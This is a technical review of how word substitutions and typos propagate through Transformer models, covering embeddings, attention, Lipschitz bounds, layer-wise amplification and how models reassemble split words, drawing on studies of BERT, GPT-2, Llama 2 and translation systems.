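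Conti, Astruc and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations*, measured how far replacing a word moves the input, depending on how common the original word is. They used a version of BERT, an encoder-only language model, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They scored each token by the logarithm of its frequency, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and divided the scores into ten ranges. For each range they selected 50 sentences, or fewer at the top of the scale, where there were too few different tokens. They then replaced one token in each sentence with the token whose embedding had the highest cosine similarity to the original's, and measured the distance between the old and new inputs.

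The distance tended to be larger for rarer tokens. In a related test on 500 sequences from the reviews, the replacements that moved the input least mostly involved punctuation marks and numbers.

Conti and colleagues suggest that common tokens are more likely to have close neighbours with similar meanings, and that rare words matter more to the meaning of a sentence. Only the lack of close neighbours can explain this result, because the distance at the embedding layer depends on the two tokens and not on the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

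The result may not hold for translation models, which Conti and colleagues did not test. The word2vec vectors that Gong and colleagues describe would even suggest the opposite. If the embeddings of rare words all stay close to the origin, they are also close to one another, so replacing one rare word with another changes the embedding only slightly, however different their meanings.

Xu, Aw and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing the Vulnerability of NMT in Input Perturbations*, connect rarity with bad translations. They define a "noisy word" as any word, valid or invalid, that is unusual in its context or too infrequent in the training data. They argue that the "less jointly trained" embedding of such a word disturbs the hidden states of the other words, which they call noise propagation. The argument is plausible, and a training method they based on it improved translation, but they did not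 measure how well trained the embeddings were or whether the worse ones caused more disturbance.

In a Chinese sentence about scoring points quickly in a game, the word *zei* is slang for "very", but its ordinary meaning is "thief". The model wrote "take points thief fast". It had evidently learned a usable embedding for *zei*, since it produced the word's usual translation, so the error seems to have a different cause. The embedding table has only one row for both senses, so the later layers must choose between them.

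### Distance and damage

The embedding layer sets the size and direction of the initial difference between the two inputs. It does not enlarge that difference or spread it to other words, so any harm to the translation of those words must arise later in the model.

The size of the initial difference does not determine the damage by itself. The approximation that Michel and colleagues used in their search shows why. Let $e$ be the old embedding, $e'$ the new one, and $g$ the gradient, a vector that points in the direction in which moving $e$ increases the model's error fastest. The change in the error is then roughly

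$$\Delta L \approx (e' - e)\cdot g = \|e' - e\|\;\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the move and the gradient. Distance is only one of the three factors. A long move at right angles to the gradient has little effect, while a short move along it can have a large one. The gradient also depends on the whole sentence, so the same substitution may be harmless in one sentence and damaging in another. The formula is accurate only for small moves, and the gap between two words may be too wide for it.

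No study appears to have directly correlated embedding distance with damage in a translation model. The closest evidence comes from Michel and colleagues, who compared an unrestricted search with one limited to the ten nearest neighbours. With the limit, the loss in translation quality fell from 24–25% to 19–21% for Transformers, and from 25–27% to 15–17% for recurrent networks. Closer substitutions did less harm, but for Transformers most of the harm remained. Some of the improvement must also come from near neighbours changing the meaning of the source less.

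*Towards Understanding Neural Machine Translation with Word Importance* (He, Tu and colleagues, 2019) provides indirect evidence that moving a word's embedding further can do less damage to the translation. The paper compares the effects of deleting a word, setting its embedding to zero, and replacing it with another word of the same part of speech in a Chinese–English Transformer. Deletion did the most harm and replacement the least. If all embeddings have the same length, setting one to zero moves it by that length, while replacing it with that of an unrelated word moves it 1.41 times as far. The replacements therefore moved the embeddings further than zeroing did, unless words of the same part of speech have a cosine similarity above 0.5.

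The choice of word also made a large difference. He et al. used the model's gradients to estimate how important each word was. When they set the embeddings of the five most important words to zero, BLEU fell by 55%, to a score more than four points lower than when they did the same to five random words. Choosing frequent words lowered BLEU only slightly more than choosing at random.

Rare words may matter for a reason unrelated to distance. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (*The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, 2019) found that in the encoders of translation models, rare tokens generally influence the other tokens more than frequent ones do. Changing a rare word could therefore do more harm, even if its embedding is good, because the rest of the sentence depends on it more.

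## How attention spreads the change to the other words

A substitution changes only one row of the grid of vectors that enters the encoder. Self-attention in the first layer spreads this change to all the other rows, by amounts that depend on what the model has learned.

### The attention formula

An attention head multiplies the input vector at each position $i$ by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. It compares the query at one position with the keys at all positions, turns the resulting scores into weights, and averages the values with those weights:

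$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} p_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here $n$ is the number of positions, $d$ is the number of entries in a key, and $z_i$ is the head's output at position $i$. The weights $p_{ij}$ are all positive and sum to one.

Suppose the token at position $c$ changes. Its value $v_c$ changes, which changes every output because each one includes some of $v_c$. Its key $k_c$ also changes, so every other position scores it differently. A higher score reduces the weight on all the other words, and a lower score increases it.

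A small example shows both routes. One position gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three words with values of 1, 0 and −1, and then the third word changes:

| Change to the third word | Weights | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.575 |
| Value from −1 to −3 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.395 |
| Score from 0 to 2 | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | 0 |
| Both | 0.422, 0.155, 0.422 | −0.845 |

Changing only the value moves the output by 0.180. Changing only the score moves it by 0.575, even though all three values stay the same. Making both changes moves it by 1.420, more than the sum of the separate effects, because the higher score gives more weight to the new value.

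The first word has 2.72 times the weight of the second both before and after the change. A substitution can't alter how a position divides its remaining weight among the intact words, at least in the first layer, where the other inputs are still the same. Let $m$ be the average value of the intact words under that division, which is 0.731 in the example. If $p$ and $v$ are the old weight and value of the changed word, and $p'$ and $v'$ the new ones, the output changes by exactly

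$$z' - z = p'(v' - m) - p\,(v - m)$$

If a position gives the word little weight both before and after the substitution, its output changes little unless the word's old and new values are very far apart. If the weight stays at 1%, the output moves by 1% of the distance between those values. So a substitution affects every position, but the effect may be negligible at most of them.

At the changed word's position, the query changes too, so all the attention weights there can change. From the second layer onwards, the same can happen at every position, because the vectors of the intact words have also changed. A typo that adds a token can do this even in the first layer, because it shifts the positions of the words after it.

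### The "butterfly effect" and "noise propagation"

Cheng and colleagues argue that recurrence and attention let each word influence the translation model's predictions anywhere in the sentence, which they compare to the "butterfly effect".

That argument is correct but incomplete. In chaos theory, the butterfly effect also means that a tiny difference grows until it dominates the outcome. The synonym test doesn't show such growth in general, since most of each translation's wording stayed the same.

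They also didn't measure what attention contributed. They compared translations but didn't report how much the ordinary model's attention weights or hidden states changed. Their network was recurrent, so the difference between *bupa* and *buwei* could have reached *kunnan* through the encoder's recurrent steps, without attention. They left tests on the Transformer to future work.

Xu and colleagues argue that in Transformers, an unusual word disturbs the hidden states of the other words through the encoder's self-attention. They say this noise propagation can extend to the decoder and spoil the whole translation.

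In one of their examples, a Chinese sentence describes someone cutting their hair, cutting off "the punishment" (*chengfa*) and cutting away an awkwardness that hurt them. *Chengfa* is an ordinary word in an unfamiliar context. The Transformer produced "I got my punishment, got rid of my embarrassment", which leaves out the hair. The words for cutting hair were intact, so this looks like noise propagation. But they did not translate the same sentence with a more usual word in place of *chengfa*, so the model might have left out the hair anyway.

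The experiments measured BLEU under different training methods, not attention weights. Adding a layer that learns to restore the output of self-attention improved the scores, as one would expect if attention spreads the disturbance. But the scores could also have improved because the model learned to handle unusual words better.

### How far attention can enlarge a change

Mathematicians describe the sensitivity of a function with its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number $K$ for which

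$$\|f(X) - f(X')\| \le K\,\|X - X'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $X$ and $X'$. If $K$ is 3, the outputs are never more than three times as far apart as the inputs. For attention, $X$ is the whole grid of vectors, and the distance combines the differences at all positions.

The softmax function, which turns scores into weights, does not enlarge differences. Its Lipschitz constant limits how much the weights can change for a given change in the scores. Earlier papers gave this constant as 1, but *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves that it is exactly ½. In the example above, one score rose by 2, so the weights could have moved by at most 1, and they moved by 0.42. Any enlargement has to come from the multiplications before and after the softmax.

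*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) proved that these multiplications can enlarge a difference without limit, so standard self-attention has no Lipschitz constant. An example with three inputs, each a single number, shows why. Let the inputs be 0, $-L$ and $L$, let each score be the product of two inputs, and let the values be the inputs themselves. At the first position all scores are 0, so the weights are equal and the output is 0.

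Now move the first input slightly away from 0. The scores for $-L$ and $L$ move in opposite directions, and the weights tip towards one of them. The output then changes at a rate of

$$\frac{2L^2}{3} + \frac{1}{3}$$

times the change in the input. This is 67 for $L = 10$ and 6,667 for $L = 100$, and it has no upper limit.

The proof concerns the output at the position whose input changes, so it doesn't directly describe how a change reaches other words. It also requires some inputs to be near zero and others arbitrarily large. Layer normalisation prevents this in real Transformers by keeping the vectors within a fixed range. Kim and colleagues note that self-attention has a Lipschitz constant when its inputs are bounded, though the constant depends on the bound.

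Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, worked out how large it can be. If no input vector is longer than $R$, the constant for one attention head is at most

$$\sqrt{3}\;\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2 R^4 (4n+1) + n}$$

where $\|V\|$ and $\|A\|$ are the greatest factors by which the value matrix and the combined query and key matrices can stretch a vector. For long sentences this grows with the square root of the length $n$, so going from 25 tokens to 100 roughly doubles it.

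The constant can grow with the square root of sentence length even if no single word moves further. Suppose all $n$ positions give nearly all their weight to the same token, and that token's value moves by 1. Each output then moves by about 1, so the combined distance is about $\sqrt{n}$, which is larger in longer sentences because the change reaches more words.

Neither $R$ nor $n$ describes where the weights actually go. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, derived a bound that takes this into account:

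$$\|V\|\left(\|P\| + 2\,\|X\|^2\,\|A\|\,\max_i \|M_i\|\right)$$

The term with $\|P\|$, the size of the table of attention weights, covers changes in the values. The other term covers changes in the weights themselves, and $\|M_i\|$ is the sensitivity of the softmax at position $i$. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two largest weights at that position, this sensitivity is at most $p_1(1 - p_1 + p_2)$:

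| Weights at one position | Limit on the softmax's sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 100 equal weights | 0.01 |
| 0.99 on one word, 0.01 on another | 0.02 |
| 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 on each of two words | 0.50 |

The weights are therefore hardest to disturb when they are spread evenly across many words or concentrated on one, and easiest to disturb when two words share them equally. But if one word has nearly all the weight and that word changes, nearly all of the change in its value passes into the output.

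Yudin and colleagues tested the bound on image models, where it was tighter than earlier bounds. They also trained an image classifier with a penalty on sensitive attention patterns. On one dataset, one version of the penalty raised accuracy from 27.5% to 30.3% on images altered by an attacker, without lowering accuracy on ordinary images. On another dataset, the penalty improved accuracy under one kind of attack but slightly reduced it under a simpler one. It is unknown whether the penalty would help a translation model.

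### Why ordinary sentences are different

A Lipschitz constant measures sensitivity for the worst possible input. Castin and colleagues came close to this worst case by building inputs in which all the vectors are identical except one. Ordinary sentences don't produce such inputs, because their words differ and the model adds a different encoding at each position. At the other extreme, if all the vectors are identical and the value matrix leaves them unchanged, the outputs move no further than the inputs, however long the sentence.

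They also measured how sensitive single attention layers are on real text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT, sensitivity grew with roughly the fourth root of the length, so a passage four times as long was about 1.4 times as sensitive, compared with twice as sensitive under square-root growth. In the pretrained version of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, sensitivity sometimes grew faster than the square root of the length, apparently because longer passages also contained longer vectors.

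Even these measurements on real text probably overstate the effect of an average substitution. For each passage, they give the effect of a tiny change in the most harmful direction, which can involve every token at once, while a substitution moves only one token, toward the new word. The measurements aren't a strict upper limit, though, because a substitution is a large change and the sensitivity may be quite different at the new word than at the original.

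The bounds show that self-attention has no strong built-in protection against small changes, but they cover only the worst case. Finding out whether translation models come close to it requires measurement.

### Measurements inside language models

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, measured how attention and hidden states change when the input changes. They took 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and applied six kinds of perturbation at several rates. They ran the perturbed passages through four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, and examined the attention heads of the smallest GPT-2.

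To measure the effect on the output, they let the model continue the original and the perturbed passage, and computed the edit distance between the two continuations as a share of the longer one. For the smallest GPT-2 the averages were:

| Perturbation | 5% rate | 30% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Random words | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 |
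| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 |

The rates for typos and substitutions aren't comparable, although the typos look far worse. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 23% chance of containing at least one error. Synonyms can be compared fairly with random words, and they disturbed the output less.

The choice of replacement token also mattered. The researchers used gradients to search for harmful tokens, then put random tokens in the same positions for comparison. The harmful tokens did more damage in all six models. At the 5% rate, they gave an average distance of 0.25, compared with 0.18 for the random tokens.

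They then compared the hidden states after each layer, using a similarity score called centred kernel alignment. Similarity generally fell as the rate of perturbation rose. It was lowest for random characters and typos, and stayed fairly high for shuffled tokens. But only random tokens and shuffling keep the number of tokens the same. Random characters and typos usually change it, so the score compares positions that no longer hold the same words, and some of the apparent difference must come from this misalignment.

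For attention itself, they measured entropy, which is high when a head spreads its weight over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. They also scored each of the 144 heads for four known functions:

- A previous-token head gives its weight to the token just before the current one.
- A duplicate head gives its weight to an earlier occurrence of the current token.
- An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and gives its weight to whatever followed it.
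- A copying head makes the model more likely to output the token that has the weight.

At the 30% rate, these scores had the following rank correlations with the change in entropy:

| Head function | Characters | Typos | Tokens | Words | Synonyms | Shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | −0.22 | −0.22 | −0.47 | −0.36 | −0.20 | −0.67 |
| Duplicate | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
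| Induction | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| Copying | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Compared with other heads, those with high induction scores tended to become more diffuse, and those with high previous-token scores tended to become less diffuse. One plausible reason is that induction heads rely on repeated text, which the perturbations break up, while previous-token heads can attend one position back whatever the token is. The correlations rank the heads against one another, so they don't show whether attention as a whole became more diffuse. They also varied a lot between layers.

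The last experiment tested whether single heads carry the damage. The researchers ran GPT-2 on a perturbed passage but replaced the output of one head with its output for the original passage. They then measured how much of the damage this undid:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{O_{\text{restored}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}}{O_{\text{original}} - O_{\text{perturbed}}} \times 100$$

where $O$ is either the distance between the continuations or the model's average error in predicting the next token. They did this only for random tokens and shuffling, since the method needs matching positions.

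Restoring a head tended to help more if the head had a high copying score. For prediction error, the correlation was 0.74 with random tokens and 0.60 with shuffling. The other three functions had correlations between −0.17 and 0.25 on both measures. The correlations for copying were still 0.73 and 0.51 after controlling for the head's layer and the size of its weights, since heads with larger weights affect everything more.

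This would fit the value route, because a copying head passes on the identity of the token it reads, even if that token is wrong. But restoring a head's output undoes changes in both its attention weights and its values, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The experiment also restores the output at the changed positions, so some of the recovery may not come from preventing the spread to other words.

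Restoring a head is an intervention, but the link between copying and recovery is a correlation, and Chan and colleagues do not claim that copying causes the recovery. The head experiments also changed far more than one word, since a 30% rate affects about 38 of every 128 tokens. None of the models was a translation model, and in all of them the mask lets a change affect only later positions, so an encoder may spread a single substitution quite differently.

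### How attention can limit the damage

The mixing that exposes intact words to a bad one also lets the model use the intact words to compensate. In the three-word example, changing the third value to −3 moved the output from 0.575 to 0.395. If the new word's score also falls from 0 to −2, its weight drops to 0.013 and the output is 0.682, which is closer to the original. A head that gave the word zero weight would output 0.731, the weighted average of the intact words' values, however extreme the new value was.

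Xu and colleagues' training method is meant to make the model's representation of an unusual word depend less on the word's own embedding and more on its neighbours. A reader does much the same with *zei* in the sentence about the game, using the context to work out that it means "very" rather than "thief".

Tsuji and colleagues looked for this kind of repair in ten language models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models had to name a word from its definition, such as "cygnet" from "a young swan". Some definitions contained a typo. For each attention head, the researchers compared how concentrated its attention was in the misspelled definition, the correct one, and the correct one split on purpose.

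In all ten models, the heads that reacted most strongly to a typo spread their attention more widely. The researchers concluded that these heads repair typos by drawing on the wider context. However, their score is biased towards this result because it subtracts the higher of the two concentrations for correct text, so a head also counts as spreading its attention when its concentration with the typo lies between those two.

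They then removed the 1.5% of heads that reacted most strongly, and compared this with removing the same number at random. The accuracy of the Gemma 2 models on definitions with one typo was:

| Model | All heads | Without the reacting heads | Without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| 9 billion parameters | 93% | 81% | 76% |
| 27 billion parameters | 95% | 67% | 33% |

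The smallest model was the only one in which removing the reacting heads did more harm than removing random ones. Its accuracy fell by 19 points on correct definitions but only 11 on definitions with a typo, so these heads do not seem to specialise in fixing typos. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish heads that fix typos from heads that typos disturb.

Comparisons between designs are better evidence that attention isn't harmful on balance. In tests that included machine translation, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) found in *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* that models built on self-attention withstood harmful edits better than recurrent networks. In Fadaee and Monz's experiments, too, the Transformer's translations showed major changes less often than the recurrent network's. If direct connections between all positions were the main cause of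 sensitivity, Transformers should have been the more sensitive design. But the two designs differ in other ways, and recurrent translators also use attention in the decoder, so these results don't isolate the effect of self-attention.

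## Whether later layers amplify the change or repair it

After the first encoder layer, the hidden states for the original and the perturbed sentence differ at every position, though most of the differences may be tiny. The remaining layers can enlarge, preserve or shrink these differences. Growth from one layer to the next is called amplification, and the idea that the effect of one changed word builds up through the network depends on it.

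### The difference from one layer to the next

A residual connection adds each layer's result to its input. If $h_l$ is the grid of hidden states after layer $l$, and $F_l$ stands for everything that the next layer adds, then

$$h_{l+1} = h_l + F_l(h_l)$$

The perturbed sentence passes through the same layer, so its hidden states $h'_l$ obey the same equation. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the new difference, where $d_l = h'_l - h_l$ is the old one:

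$$d_{l+1} = d_l + F_l(h'_l) - F_l(h_l) \approx d_l + J_l\,d_l$$

Here $J_l$ is the layer's local derivative, a matrix that describes how the added part responds to a small change in the layer's input. The layer passes the old difference through unchanged and adds its response to that difference.

Let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of $F_l$. The response is at most $L$ times as long as the old difference, so the new difference is at most $1 + L$ times as long. Over six layers, the difference can grow to at most $1.2^6 = 2.99$ times its original length if $L$ is 0.2, and 11.4 times if $L$ is 0.5.

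The difference grows this much only if the response points in the same direction as the existing difference in every layer. In general, its length follows from

$$\|d + Jd\|^2 = \|d\|^2 + \|Jd\|^2 + 2\,d\cdot Jd$$

The last term is positive if the response reinforces the difference, zero if the two are at right angles, and negative if the response opposes the difference. Suppose that the response always has its greatest possible length. After six layers, an initial difference of 1 becomes:

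| Direction of the response | $L = 0.2$ | $L = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the difference | 2.99 | 11.39 |
| At right angles to it | 1.12 | 1.95 |
| Opposite to it | 0.26 | 0.02 |

With an $L$ of 0.2, the bound allows the same six layers to triple a difference or cut it to about a quarter, so it doesn't predict amplification. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random directions are nearly at right angles, so layer responses with no systematic direction would enlarge the difference only a little. Trained layers are not random, though, and only measurements can show whether they amplify the difference or shrink it.

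Designers can narrow the range by shrinking what each layer adds to its input. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) shows that this tightens the bound on how far apart two outputs can be. For example, halving the added part lowers the bound for $L = 0.5$ from 11.4 to $1.25^6 = 3.8$. Shrinking the added part also limits how much of a difference the layers can cancel.

### What normalisation does to the difference

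The recursion applies to models that normalise each sub-layer's input. The original Transformer instead applies layer normalisation to the sum of each sub-layer's input and output, which changes the difference again.

A simple version, RMSNorm, shows how. It divides a vector $x$ by $S$, the root mean square of its entries, and its derivative is

$$J_{\text{norm}} = \frac{1}{S}\left(I - \frac{x\,x^{\top}}{\|x\|^2}\right)$$

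The bracket removes the part of the difference that points along $x$. If the perturbed vector is just a longer version of the original, the two become identical. The factor $1/S$ rescales the rest, so an $S$ of 4 cuts it to a quarter and an $S$ of 0.5 doubles it. Standard layer normalisation does the same after subtracting the mean. It then multiplies each entry by a learned number (see the formula in Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025, *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*), which can enlarge the difference again.

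Models that normalise only the inputs to their sub-layers add each sub-layer's output to a running sum without rescaling the sum. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, note that the variance of this sum is likely to be larger in higher layers. The raw distance between the hidden states for the original and changed inputs can therefore overstate how much the change has been amplified. Suppose that a hidden state grows in length from 10 to 40 while the difference grows from 1 to 2. The raw distance has doubled, but the difference has fallen from 10% of the hidden state's length to 5%. The next sub-layer works on a normalised copy of the hidden state, so the effect of the difference on that sub-layer depends on the percentage.

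*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this problem by defining amplification as the relative change in the output scores divided by the relative change in the input. Few studies of perturbed text report such a ratio.

Liu and colleagues also describe an "amplification effect" in Transformers for translation, but they changed the model's parameters rather than its input. They added small random numbers to the parameters of untrained networks and measured how much the encoder's output changed. The squared change grew in proportion to the number of layers when the network normalised the sum of each sub-layer's input and output, as the original Transformer does. It grew only with the logarithm of the number of layers when the network normalised each sub-layer's input instead.

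This result doesn't apply to a changed input word. Changing the parameters disturbs every layer directly, so the total disturbance grows with depth even if no layer amplifies what it receives, whereas a substituted word disturbs the network directly only at the input. Training also changes how layers respond, and Liu and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training continues.

### Rising distances in BERT

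Conti and colleagues followed single substitutions through the 12 layers of their BERT film-review classifier. In each of 500 reviews, they found the five tokens that moved the input least when replaced by their nearest neighbours. They measured how far apart the hidden states of the original and edited reviews were after each layer. The average distance rose with depth until the last layer, where it fell. The distances also varied more in the deeper layers.

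They attribute the fall to the classification task, since fine-tuning adapts the last layer to it most. This is plausible, because the model only has to label a review positive or negative, and a different comma shouldn't affect the label. A translation encoder has to pass on far more detail, so its last layer may not shrink differences in the same way.

The rise is harder to interpret, but it is more likely to come from the change spreading to other words than from growing hidden states. The distance covers the whole review, so it rises as the change reaches more words, even if none of their hidden states changes more than the replaced token's did. Growing hidden states are less likely to be the cause because BERT normalises its sums as the original Transformer does, although the learned multipliers can still change the size of the states from layer to layer.

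The substitutions were also unusually mild, since most of them replaced punctuation marks and numbers. Replacing an important noun could produce a different pattern.

A given distance may not mean the same thing in different layers. For the word "ashamed" in one review, the closest embeddings to its hidden state after the first layer were those of "ashamed", "embarrassed" and "shame". After the last layer, they included those of "2005" and "courses". By then the hidden state no longer represented the word in a form comparable to the embeddings.

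### Growth, plateau and contraction

In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) tested much smaller changes. They added short random vectors to the embedding of one token in a DeepSeek language model with 1.5 billion parameters and measured the resulting difference after each layer. The difference grew quickly in the first few layers, stayed roughly level through the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. They found the same pattern in Phi-4-mini, which has 3.8 billion parameters.

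They also calculated how much each component could enlarge a small difference. Attention and the feed-forward networks could both enlarge differences in the most sensitive direction at every layer. The feed-forward networks also enlarged differences in random directions on average, except in the first few layers, and this effect grew towards the final layers.

In the whole network, however, the difference grew fastest in the early layers, where the feed-forward networks stretched least, and shrank in the last layers, where they stretched most. The sensitivity of separate components is therefore a poor predictor of how much the complete model amplifies a change.

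Normalisation could explain part of the mismatch. If the hidden states are small in the early layers and large in the late ones, dividing by their size shrinks a late difference much more before it reaches the feed-forward network. Jaca and colleagues attribute the contraction to the model converging on a prediction for the next token. An encoder doesn't predict the next token, so the contraction may be weaker or absent there.

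If the hidden states keep growing through the middle layers, as they tend to in models of this type, a plateau in the raw distance means the relative difference is shrinking.

### What proportional growth means for the butterfly analogy

Jaca and colleagues repeated the experiment with initial changes of different sizes. In the plateau, the difference was proportional to the initial change raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, so an initial change ten times as large produced a difference about 9.8 times as large. This relationship did not hold for very small changes, because rounding errors in the model's 16-bit arithmetic set a minimum size for the difference.

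Within the tested range, halving the initial change roughly halved its effect, and the layers had no threshold above which a slightly larger change produced a completely different hidden state.

This doesn't show that the effect was small. Layers that multiplied every difference by 1,000 would also produce a proportional response. So would a chaotic system over a fixed time, because the standard formula for chaotic growth is itself proportional to the initial difference:

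$$\|\delta(t)\| \approx \|\delta(0)\|\,e^{\lambda t}$$

In this formula, exponential growth over time distinguishes chaos and requires a positive $\lambda$. The growth across layers didn't follow that pattern, since it stopped after the first few layers and later reversed. The exponent of 0.993 is compatible with the butterfly analogy, but the levelling off is evidence against applying the analogy to the layers.

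Jaca and colleagues describe the model as chaotic, mainly because of how it behaves when generating text. In about 90% of pairs of runs with slightly different inputs, both runs chose the same tokens for a while, and the distance between their hidden states could even shrink. Then one run chose a different token, and the two texts quickly diverged. Exponential curves fitted the divergence poorly because it came in jumps. The most abrupt step was therefore the choice of a token, which happens after the last layer.

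The experiment's result may not apply to a real word substitution, which is a far larger change. The standard perturbations in the study had a length of at most 0.0005. If embeddings have length 1, a near-synonym can easily be 0.63 away, over a thousand times as far. The model's response could stop being proportional to the size of the change long before that distance.

### Putting a broken word back together

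Layers can also undo some of the damage from a typo by combining the word pieces into one representation of the intended word. Researchers call this combining of pieces detokenization, and models also need it for rare words.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for it in the 32-layer, seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's language model Llama 2. They first tested whether the model distinguishes real words from nonsense made by shuffling word pieces. A simple classifier given only the hidden state at the last piece could barely tell them apart in the first layers, but reached 89% accuracy by layer 13. Given the hidden state at the second-to-last piece instead, it reached only 61%, so information about the whole word seems to collect at its last piece.

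They then took words that normally have a single token and broke them up, either by splitting the correct spelling or by adding a typo. The typos swapped two neighbouring letters, deleted a letter or inserted one. After each layer, the researchers checked whether the hidden state at the last piece was closer to the embedding of the original word than to any other in the vocabulary:

| Input | Match at the best layer | Match in at least one layer |
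|---|---|---|
| Correct word, split on purpose | over 80% | 93% |
| Word with a typo | about 40% | 66% |

The model recovered most split words but far fewer misspelled ones, which suggests that wrong letters cause more trouble than splitting. For a third of the misspelled words, no layer produced a match.

However, the measure is strict. A hidden state can carry most of a word's meaning and still count as a failure because it is slightly closer to the embedding of the word's plural. A match also doesn't prove that later layers use the recovered word.

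To test this, Kaplan and colleagues split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and looked for outputs of the feed-forward networks that matched the complete word. They found these in about 5% of the layers. When they removed them, the share of words that the model recovered fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen outputs had almost no effect.

They repeated the test on a task that requires knowing the word. The model had to complete a sentence of the form "The capital of [country] is", with the country's name split into two tokens:

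| Condition | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| Country name as one token | 95% |
| Country name split in two | 88% |
| Split, random feed-forward outputs removed | 74% |
| Split, matching feed-forward outputs removed | 41% |

Removing any feed-forward outputs did some harm, probably because the same networks help the model recall facts. Removing the ones that matched the country's name did much more harm, so the model was using the recovered word. The test covers only correctly spelled names, so it is less certain that the model uses this process to the same extent for typos. In a separate experiment on misspelled words, feed-forward outputs matched the intended word in at least one layer 70% of the time, usually a few layers before the hidden state did.

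Attention has to act first because a feed-forward network processes each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues found that in two-token words, the second token attended heavily to the first in the early layers, and that this attention then fell by up to 90%.

The weights of GPT-2 fit this account. Kamoda and colleagues analysed its first attention layer without running any text through it, and found that attention is stronger between nearby tokens and that some heads favour pieces that belong together. For the piece "tarian", for example, the highest-scoring earlier token in one head was "Liber", which completes "Libertarian". These pairings may be less useful for the unusual pieces left by a typo, although the analysis didn't cover typos.

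### Why some words stay broken

Whether the model recovers a split word depends on where the word is split. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) split "advanced" in two ways. When it was split into "ad" and "vanced", Llama 2 predicted much the same next words as it did for the whole word, such as "technology". When it was split into "advance" and "d", Llama 2 predicted "raft" and "iet", apparently treating the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

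The measure of success was the cosine similarity, at layer 30 of 32, between the hidden state at a split word's last piece and the hidden state for the same word as a single token. Among the fifth of split words with the highest similarity, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the unbroken word in 78% of cases, compared with 24% among the lowest fifth.

To find out which components were responsible, they compared pairs of words that shared one piece:

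| Pieces | Similarity to the unbroken word |
|---|---|
| po + or | 0.91 |
| err + or | 0.48 |
| fo + lder | 0.94 |
| fo + od | 0.51 |

They then copied the output of a single component from the successful word's run into the failed word's run. If this moved the final hidden state towards the successful word, the component had carried information about that word.

In pairs such as "poor" and "error", which share the last piece, copying the attention output in the model's second layer had the largest effect, closing 53% of the gap. In pairs such as "folder" and "food", which share the first piece, copying that output closed only 1%, while copying the feed-forward output closed 53%. So attention brings information about the first piece to the last one, and the feed-forward network combines the two.

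Kaplan and colleagues describe the second step as retrieving a stored word, but Busigin and Pinter found a more gradual process. When they increased the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95, without the sudden jump they would expect from a simple lookup.

The more pieces a word is split into, the more layers the model needs to assemble it. Counting layers from zero, most of the relevant information had reached the last piece by layer 2 for words in two pieces and by layer 6 for words in six. A typo that splits a word into more pieces may therefore delay a usable representation of the word until a later layer.

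The same two steps appeared in all twelve language models tested, but the number of layers varied. Models that encode the relative distance between tokens completed most of the process within one to five layers. Models with a learned vector for each absolute position needed five to ten. The original Transformer uses fixed position vectors, so it belongs to neither group. If fixed vectors worked like learned ones, a six-layer encoder would have few layers left, if any, after repairing a word.

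The outcome was often predictable from an early layer. For Llama 2, Busigin and Pinter calculated a single direction in the space of hidden states that separated the most successful splits from the least successful. In layer 2, a randomly chosen success scored higher along this direction than a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. But these were artificial splits of correctly spelled, known words. A typo also removes or replaces letters, so failures on typos may have additional causes.

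### Neurons that react to typos

Tsuji and colleagues searched the feed-forward networks for neurons that respond to typos. A neuron is one entry of the long vector in the middle of a feed-forward network. Using the same word-definition task, they scored neurons much as they had scored attention heads, by comparing each neuron's average activation on misspelled and correct definitions. They called the highest-scoring 0.5% "typo neurons".

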